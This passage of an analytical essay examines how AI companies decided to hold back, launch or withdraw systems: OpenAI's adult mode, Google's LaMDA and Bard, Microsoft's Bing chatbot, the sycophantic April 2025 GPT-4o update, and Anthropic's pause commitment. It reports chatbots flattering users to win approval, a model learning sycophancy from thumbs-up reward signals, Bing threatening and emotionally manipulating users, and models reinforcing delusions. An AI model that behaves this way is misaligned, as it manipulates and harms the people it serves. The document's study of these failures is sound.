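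The researchers looked only for cases in which an owner had abandoned a harmful algorithm or critics had demanded that the owner abandon it, and chose those with enough public documents to build a timeline. Public criticism is common in these cases partly because of how the researchers searched. Comparing successful and unsuccessful campaigns can suggest what helps critics succeed, but it misses systems that developers drop in private.

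Some of the 24 successes were also partial. Johnson and colleagues count an algorithm as abandoned if at least one user stopped using it. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction product, but the company that sold it changed its name a month later and stayed in business. Chappidi and Singh are stricter and exclude many such cases. Even so, several of their survey respondents expected their organisations to resume an abandoned project when they had more staff or time.

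### OpenAI's "adult mode"

OpenAI's decision to shelve an erotic version of ChatGPT shows how hard it can be to identify why a company abandoned a system. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised erotica for verified adults in October 2025. According to Futurism, the promise surprised many staff and executives. The launch was planned for December, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. That month Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the main product.

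In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisory council on its plan for an erotic mode. The members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age check. One adviser, citing people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued with the project.

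The age check estimates whether users are under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. At one point it misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT every week. If the rate applied evenly, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Many of those teenagers would never have looked for erotica. To misclassify fewer than 1 million, OpenAI would have had to cut the error rate to under 1 per cent. A stricter check would also block more adults, and some already complained that ChatGPT classified them as teenagers. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

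In early March OpenAI again postponed the launch of ChatGPT's Adult Mode. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported that a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and still believed in "treating adults like adults". On 26 March OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. This time it said it wanted long-term research into the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decided, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026).

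The Financial Times, which broke the news, reported several other pressures, and Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* gives the fullest account of that report. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and a former senior employee said the issue had contributed to their departure. Investors saw little profit in the feature compared with the risk to the company's reputation. Engineers were struggling to make models produce material they had been trained to avoid, and to filter illegal content out of the training data. The age check still had an error rate above 10 per cent. OpenAI was also cutting what it called "side quests" to focus on productivity tools before a possible stock market listing, and announced the end of its video app, Sora, in the same week.

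### Would the warning have been enough?

At least four of Chappidi and Singh's six reasons for abandoning an AI system apply to adult mode: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems and organisational dynamics. Legal concerns are a plausible fifth, because families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and US regulators were investigating how chatbots affect children. Because several reasons were present at once, it is unclear what OpenAI would have done if there had been only one. Each might have been enough alone, in which case removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome.

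The advisers' warning does not seem to have been enough to make OpenAI drop the feature, since OpenAI heard it in January and still planned to launch in early March. The wish to cut side projects may have been enough, because it also led OpenAI to end Sora. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that OpenAI gave this reason for both decisions.

The safety and business concerns about adult mode overlapped. Investors feared for OpenAI's reputation partly because the feature could hurt people, and OpenAI might have kept it if nobody had objected. Problems with the age check may also have left it unfinished when the company started looking for projects to drop. Most likely, the warnings made the feature harder to launch, so OpenAI gave it up more readily when its strategy changed.

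A single label can hide these details. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) is an entry in a public log of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary. It attributes the March delay to the risk that the age check would fail, although OpenAI had publicly blamed other priorities. A researcher who relied on the entry would count the delay as a success for safety warnings. Companies' own explanations also need checking, including when they cite safety. OpenAI did so when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

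Internal records from January to March 2026 would be the best evidence of why OpenAI stopped. If they showed that OpenAI had set a maximum error rate for the age check in advance, and stopped because the system exceeded it, the safety explanation would be much stronger. OpenAI's later behaviour can also help. If the age check becomes accurate and the promised research is reassuring, but OpenAI still doesn't launch, business reasons probably mattered more. If it has engineers to spare and wants the revenue, but keeps waiting for the research, safety probably mattered more.

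OpenAI's hold on adult mode has lasted so far. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that OpenAI was still considering the feature but had no launch date, and that the old restrictions still applied. OpenAI had apparently not revived it by mid-November, when it announced new tools against child sexual abuse material. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reported that the company had also launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI has never said that it has given up adult mode, so its decision is still a delay rather than an abandonment.

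## Google and Microsoft chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Between 2020 and 2022, Google repeatedly refused to release a chatbot that its researchers had built. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, Google released a chatbot, although two of its reviewers had recommended against it. This is a rare case of one company facing much the same concerns under different competitive pressure.

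### Google holds back Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's video service YouTube, began the chatbot as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted to give outsiders at least limited access to it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The main account of what followed is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Its chief named source, Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

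Google had adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on identifying drone targets for the US military. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users manipulated it into producing statements supporting Hitler.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer architecture behind ChatGPT, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas objected to keeping it private and asked Google to give outside researchers access, build LaMDA into its voice assistant, and offer a public demo. Unnamed people told the Journal that executives turned the pair down several times, citing safety and fairness at least once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay but would not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbots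 to the public the next year.

Google slightly relaxed its restrictions on LaMDA in August 2022, when it let people try the model in a set of controlled demos, according to Gizmodo. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, says the company had considered a release that May but decided against it when his claim began to cause internal controversy. Google fired him and said his concerns lacked merit. If he is right about the timing, Google held LaMDA back partly because of a warning it did not believe.

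Pichai still describes withholding LaMDA during these years as a choice made for safety. In Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he says that LaMDA was not yet reliable enough. But current and former employees told the Journal that executives also feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue. Shazeer has said that large companies weigh the risk of launching something that can say anything against the potential gain. While no rival had a popular chatbot, Google gave up little by waiting. Safety and profit both favored withholding LaMDA, so we can't infer from that decision how much Google would have sacrificed for safety.

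In late 2020 Google blocked a paper on the risks of large language models by its leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, saying the research was not rigorous enough. Both soon left the company in disputed circumstances. In January 2022 Google refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on the privacy and security risks of the largest models.

### The launch of Bard

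Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022 and expected the public to forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment" (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, republished by Insurance Journal, 2023). That month Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary. She said products would still need to score 100 per cent on child safety, but on fairness Google "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

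*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article republished by Communications Today, draws on a recording, reviewed by its reporters, in which Gennai tells her staff about a meeting with Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker. According to Gennai, Walker told research and safety executives that AI was "the company priority" and asked them to raise their concerns and get in line. Some of them answered that they would keep to their safety standards. The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her staff, but it is only her recollection of what Walker said.

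Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own. Bard then made a mistake about a space telescope in a public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts*.

Google also asked its employees to try Bard before the launch. In screenshots that Bloomberg saw, one employee called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. Someone posted a message in an internal group asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

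In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk assessment that recommended blocking the release. Gennai and the unnamed people who spoke to the two newspapers disagree about what she did with the assessment.

| Point at issue | Unnamed people | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation to block | She removed it | Reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead |
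| The severity of the risks | She played it down | She corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks |
| Who decided | She overruled her reviewers | A group of senior leaders, who received her analysis |

In her first answer, Gennai gives a reason for removing the recommendation and does not deny removing it. The second disagreement is harder to resolve without comparing the two versions of the document. Even if her account is accurate, the senior leaders may have received a full list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it thought Bard was not ready, which an executive could reasonably treat as separate information.

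Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. The company said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, and Gennai pointed to disclaimers and added safeguards. The warnings may therefore have changed the form of the launch without stopping it. Later that year Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google's search business, testified at an antitrust trial that Google had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. She said Google had been hesitant because the technology was new and made mistakes. In October, *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023), written by two Google executives, still called it "an early experiment".

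### Microsoft launches Bing Chat

In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer, before ChatGPT appeared, chief executive Satya Nadella decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft also had less to lose than Google and could gain customers, because its search engine, Bing, was far smaller.

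Microsoft began testing an early version of its chatbot, called Sydney, in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reports that when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resemble what other people saw three months later. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post, noted that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. The complaint may never have reached anyone who worked on the chatbot.

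Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review advanced models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker investigation reporting that McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, heard about "the breach" from an employee as she left a meeting. In the same article, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said people had more or less ignored it. Microsoft says it did use the review process for GPT-4, which is consistent with Campbell's testimony if the review came after the Indian trial.

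OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft to slow down as well. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, in which OpenAI warned that an inadequately trained model could give Bing's users strange answers. The prediction turned out to be right. OpenAI knew the model better than anybody, but Microsoft had some reason to wonder about OpenAI's motives because ChatGPT competed with Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", according to Sentinel Assam.

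Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023. A week later Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours. It told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and he came away "deeply unsettled", as Fortune (2023) reported. Bing also compared another journalist to Hitler.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports that Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day because, an executive explained, very long conversations could confuse the model. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings. The message limits made the alarming conversations less likely but did not change how the model would behave in a long one. Microsoft soon prepared to relax the limits, according to an update quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

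Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended the launch, saying such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of lab testing, but if Gupta's post is genuine, the behaviour had already been discovered in Microsoft's own trial months earlier.

In March, after Bing Chat was already public, another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that Microsoft could fix later. Because he sent it after the launch, the email reflects the mood in part of the company, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft launched the chatbot.

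### Did competition change Google's mind?

Competition could have changed Google's decision without changing anyone's view of the danger. Take the developer from the earlier example, which gains 10 from a safe launch and loses 50 if harm occurs. It goes ahead when the probability of harm, p, is below 17 per cent. Now suppose that a rival's product will cost it 10 in lost customers unless it launches. It will go ahead whenever

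10(1 − p) − 50p > −10

which is true when p is below about 33 per cent. The developer now accepts twice the risk, much as a team that learns it is behind does in the race model.

But a developer might also launch a chatbot it had earlier held back because it now thinks the risk is lower. Suppose it accepts a risk of up to 17 per cent and first estimates the risk at 25 per cent. If it then watches a rival's chatbot in public use and lowers its estimate to 15 per cent, it would launch without changing its limit. From outside, this would look the same as raising the limit.

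Google had learned a good deal by March 2023. It said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. ChatGPT had attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users, so demand was no longer in doubt. Google could also see which kinds of harm were common from nearly four months of public use, and what to guard against from Bing's troubles in February. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for release, and that the excitement about chatbots made it want to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

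Gennai's remark about fairness scores is the best evidence that the standard moved too. If better systems or better information were the whole explanation, Google could have kept its old standard and found that Bard met it. The remark also suggests that the effect was limited, because the child safety requirement stayed at 100 per cent. The case that competition lowered the standard would be much stronger if Bard turned out to have scored no better on the same fairness tests than the versions of Meena and LaMDA that Google had refused to release.

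Competition probably brought Bard's launch forward and lowered at least one of the standards it had to meet. Microsoft's case differs somewhat, because its leaders overrode their ethicists' concerns when they saw an opportunity to take business from Google, before any rival chatbot threatened the company.

### Were the launches defensible?

Most of the harms the reviewers feared were modest compared with the disasters that worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Chatbots would invent facts, insult people and repeat prejudices, but users could often check an answer or close the window. An Associated Press reporter who tried Bard after its release found it tamer than Bing and saw no disturbing behaviour, according to Fortune (2023). Some Google employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. If so, people who chose it over ChatGPT were slightly better off, and holding Bard back would have protected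 nobody. Campbell also said the GPT-4 model in the Indian trial did not present a huge risk.

Companies could also learn from real users. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him to criticise this approach. A company can learn from users while keeping their number small, and both Google and Microsoft began with limited access.

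Still, a small risk per conversation can add up. If one answer in 10 million led to a serious injury, a service giving 100 million answers a day would injure ten people daily. Some of the feared harms were also serious. Gennai's team had warned that chatbots could hurt people who grew emotionally attached to them, years before families sued OpenAI over suicides and before users' attachment to its GPT-4o model became a public issue.

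Campbell wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people followed reliably, because later models would be more powerful. Her objection had little to do with how dangerous that particular model was. By her standard, Google's decision to offer Bard as a limited experiment is easier to defend than a process in which reviewers could not recommend against the launch.

### Google's release review today

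Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary. Reviews were required only for research papers, products and deals at Google Cloud, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, so a consumer chatbot did not necessarily need one.

Google has since renamed Bard as Gemini. In 2024, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, first published its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for Google's most advanced models. It describes levels of dangerous capability, for example in cyberattacks, that call for extra protection. The framework addresses severe harm, so it would not have covered most of what Bard's reviewers wrote down. Outsiders know much less about how Google now handles ordinary faults, including whether a reviewer may recommend against a launch that the company calls an experiment, and whether decision-makers would see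 that recommendation in the reviewer's own words.

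## The GPT-4o update that testers thought felt wrong

The experts who tested a ChatGPT update for OpenAI in April 2025 had less evidence of a problem than the Google reviewers who objected to Bard in writing. They mostly had an impression that the new version behaved oddly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

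Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of human raters instead of giving better answers.

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post published within days, and in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

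### How the training changed

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a pretrained model, trains it to imitate good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

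An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from users' thumbs gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has the remaining 1 − w, the total scores are:

Honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering answer: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

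The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once w is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The main signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin as before, but it now has too little weight to determine the result.

The same arithmetic shows why testing each change separately can miss the problem. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, but suppose it adds two new signals that both favour flattery this much, each with a weight of 25 per cent. The honest answer wins by 7.25 to 6 if only one signal is added, but the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5 if both are. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them. In this update it had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user, and its early assessment was that changes which looked good individually may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

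### What the deciders had in front of them

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch. The people deciding whether to release it had four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
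| A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the launch review. It used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not normally have blocked a launch. A sycophancy test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

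OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched the update because users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The decision to release the update is understandable. Anyone who wanted to wait had to weigh a vague worry against several good results, and nobody could tell from "slightly off" what harm to expect or how likely it was. Those who made the decision may also have been guilty of motivated scepticism, but people who only wanted to get the answer right could have made the same mistake by counting results that had no bearing on the worry. Good maths results, for example, don't show whether a model flatters its users.

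The A/B test was even more misleading, because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well in the test because it flattered users.

A small test is also a poor way to find rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. In a test with 10,000 people, that would be 7. If a flattering model raised the number by half, it would be 10 or 11, and the difference could easily be chance. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would mean another 175,000 people a week. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it would have missed even the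 10 or 11 in the test.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it patched the model by changing the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

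OpenAI then promised to change how it approves launches:

- It would treat personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch review.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update first.
- It would announce small updates as well as large ones, and list their known limitations.

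It had already said in the first post that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trained on their feedback.

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

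### What employees said about the warning

OpenAI and three of its employees gave different accounts of how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But the employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The team thought this version was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

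Both accounts could be true if nobody copied the discussion into the formal test results. The people who decided to release the update might then have read only that the model felt "slightly off", even though their colleagues had already named the problem. Similarly, Google's senior leaders may have received a list of Bard's risks without the recommendation to block it. If the people who decided on the GPT-4o release had read the channel, they overruled a much clearer warning than OpenAI has admitted to. The messages would settle this, and investigators may obtain them. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states ordered OpenAI in June 2026 to hand over records on sycophancy and user retention.

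The employees also described a commercial reason to like the update. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI looks at return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates are reasonable to measure, but they don't distinguish people who return because a chatbot helps them from people who return because it flatters them.

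OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have caused their problems, or troubled people might have turned to ChatGPT more often. In either case, OpenAI had reason not to assume that rising use was a good sign.

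Some warnings dated back to 2020, when an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends and some users came to depend on them emotionally. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it.

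### Evidence of harm to users

The April update was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the harm people attribute to GPT-4o. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

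These counts show that such crises happen, but they are weak evidence of how far GPT-4o caused them. It was the default model in the most popular chatbot, so most cases would probably involve it even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. Some people would also have become ill without any chatbot, and at least one user says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide.

Comparisons between models are better evidence. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5, which OpenAI had made less validating than its predecessor, GPT-4o, was better at detecting mental health problems. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. Some of the danger therefore came from design choices that OpenAI could change.

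Many users and families have sued. Their claims are allegations, and they often concern months of conversations with GPT-4o, not the April update:

- Kristie Carrier alleges that her daughter Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times before her death in July 2025, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.
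- Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt, alleges that the chatbot endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, as described in Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026).
- An anonymous woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She says OpenAI flagged his account as a threat, but an employee reviewed it the next day and restored it, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

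Eight state governments also sued on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) points out that no court has established the allegations. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving its safeguards.

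Some plaintiffs allege that before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could release the model a day before Google presented a new one. Florida, which sued in June 2026, alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If this is true, OpenAI had overridden its own staff on the same model a year before the April update. But it wouldn't show why OpenAI released that update, which went through different tests.

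### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Many users found GPT-5 cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

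On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth its admirers wanted. It did not mention harm, but officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's harmful effects hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder.

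Both explanations may be true, and the timing suggests that the risk of lost business mattered. OpenAI backed down in August, when removing the model would have angered many paying customers. By February it had far less to lose. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used the model daily, assuming 100 million daily ChatGPT users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so the true number may have been several times higher, but it was still a small part of the business.

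OpenAI has restricted access to GPT-4o but has not abandoned it. Its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, says that software developers can still use the model in their own products.

### When should an impression stop a launch?

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the people deciding whether to release the update had a measure of its benefit but not of the testers' concern. The lack of a figure didn't show that the concern was negligible, though it is tempting to treat a concern that way when nobody can quantify it.

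The people who approved the launch could reply that testers' impressions are noisy. Experts often dislike a change in tone because it is unfamiliar, and a company that acted on every complaint would never launch anything. We also know about this warning because it turned out to be right. OpenAI had released other major updates to GPT-4o, and testers may have thought that some of those felt wrong too, even though they caused no harm.

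The reply is right that blocking a launch over any single complaint would be unworkable. Suppose ten testers try each update, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a good one slightly off. About 65 per cent of good updates would then draw at least one complaint. But if OpenAI acted only when three or more testers complained, it would hold up just 7 per cent of good updates. If each tester had a 50 per cent chance of finding a sycophantic update off, the same rule would catch about 95 per cent of those.

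These figures assume that the testers judge independently. A fair rule would have them write down their impressions before they talk to each other, to prevent an information cascade. It would also set the required number of complaints in advance, so that nobody could raise it after an inconvenient result. An exception makes sense for a tester who names a specific and serious harm, because one good reason can be stronger evidence than three vague feelings.

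Enough complaints from testers should lead to a short delay instead of a permanent block. During the delay, the testers could try to say what bothers them, and engineers could build a rough test for it. For sycophancy, they might have shown the new and old versions a hundred terrible business plans and counted how often each one praised them. If the new version had done no worse, OpenAI could have launched it a week late. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an occasional week's delay would have done little harm.

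Whoever decides on a launch should also ask whether any existing test could have revealed the problem the testers suspect. If none could, good scores on those tests are no reason to dismiss the suspicion. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence is a step towards such a rule, and in 2026 the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But in the published promise, OpenAI doesn't specify how many complaints would trigger a delay, or whether people who are judged on ChatGPT's daily use can overrule the testers again.

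## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already tried a more definite rule than the one OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

The original promise was a precommitment: a rule, fixed before the evidence arrives, about what finding will stop the work.

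### Why promise in advance?

Executives who set a limit early don't yet know which project it will stop, so they have little reason to bend it to favour a particular project. When a bad result comes in, they have to argue against their own rule, which is harder than asking for one more study. With the limit set, engineers also know which safeguards they must finish before the next launch. And if rivals are willing to slow down when others do, they have a promise to rely on.

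Most of these benefits come early, well before the main cost. Suppose a developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival promises to hold back any model whose safeguards aren't ready. It thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the promise will ever force it to wait three months. With such a long lead, waiting would cost it only three months of sales, worth 6, so the expected cost of the promise is 1.5. The promise attracts cautious customers and researchers, a benefit worth 10, so it looks worthwhile.

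Two years later the rival is one month behind, and the safeguards for a new model aren't ready. If the developer keeps its promise and waits three months, it will still lose 6 in sales, but it will now also lose 40 from customers who move to the rival and stay there. That total of 46 is more than the 15 it will lose in trust if it breaks the promise, although the model is exactly as dangerous as it would have been with a long lead.

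Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when made is no longer best when it must be carried out. The developer in the example would keep its word only if breaking it brought a penalty of more than 46, perhaps a large fine, or if somebody outside the company could block the launch. Customers and researchers who foresaw this would have given the promise little weight from the start.

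A developer can also have good reasons to change a rule, such as learning that the original limit was too strict. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer had such a reason or was just no longer willing to follow the rule. The change is easier to trust if the rule was not about to restrict a product.

### The policy from 2023 to 2025

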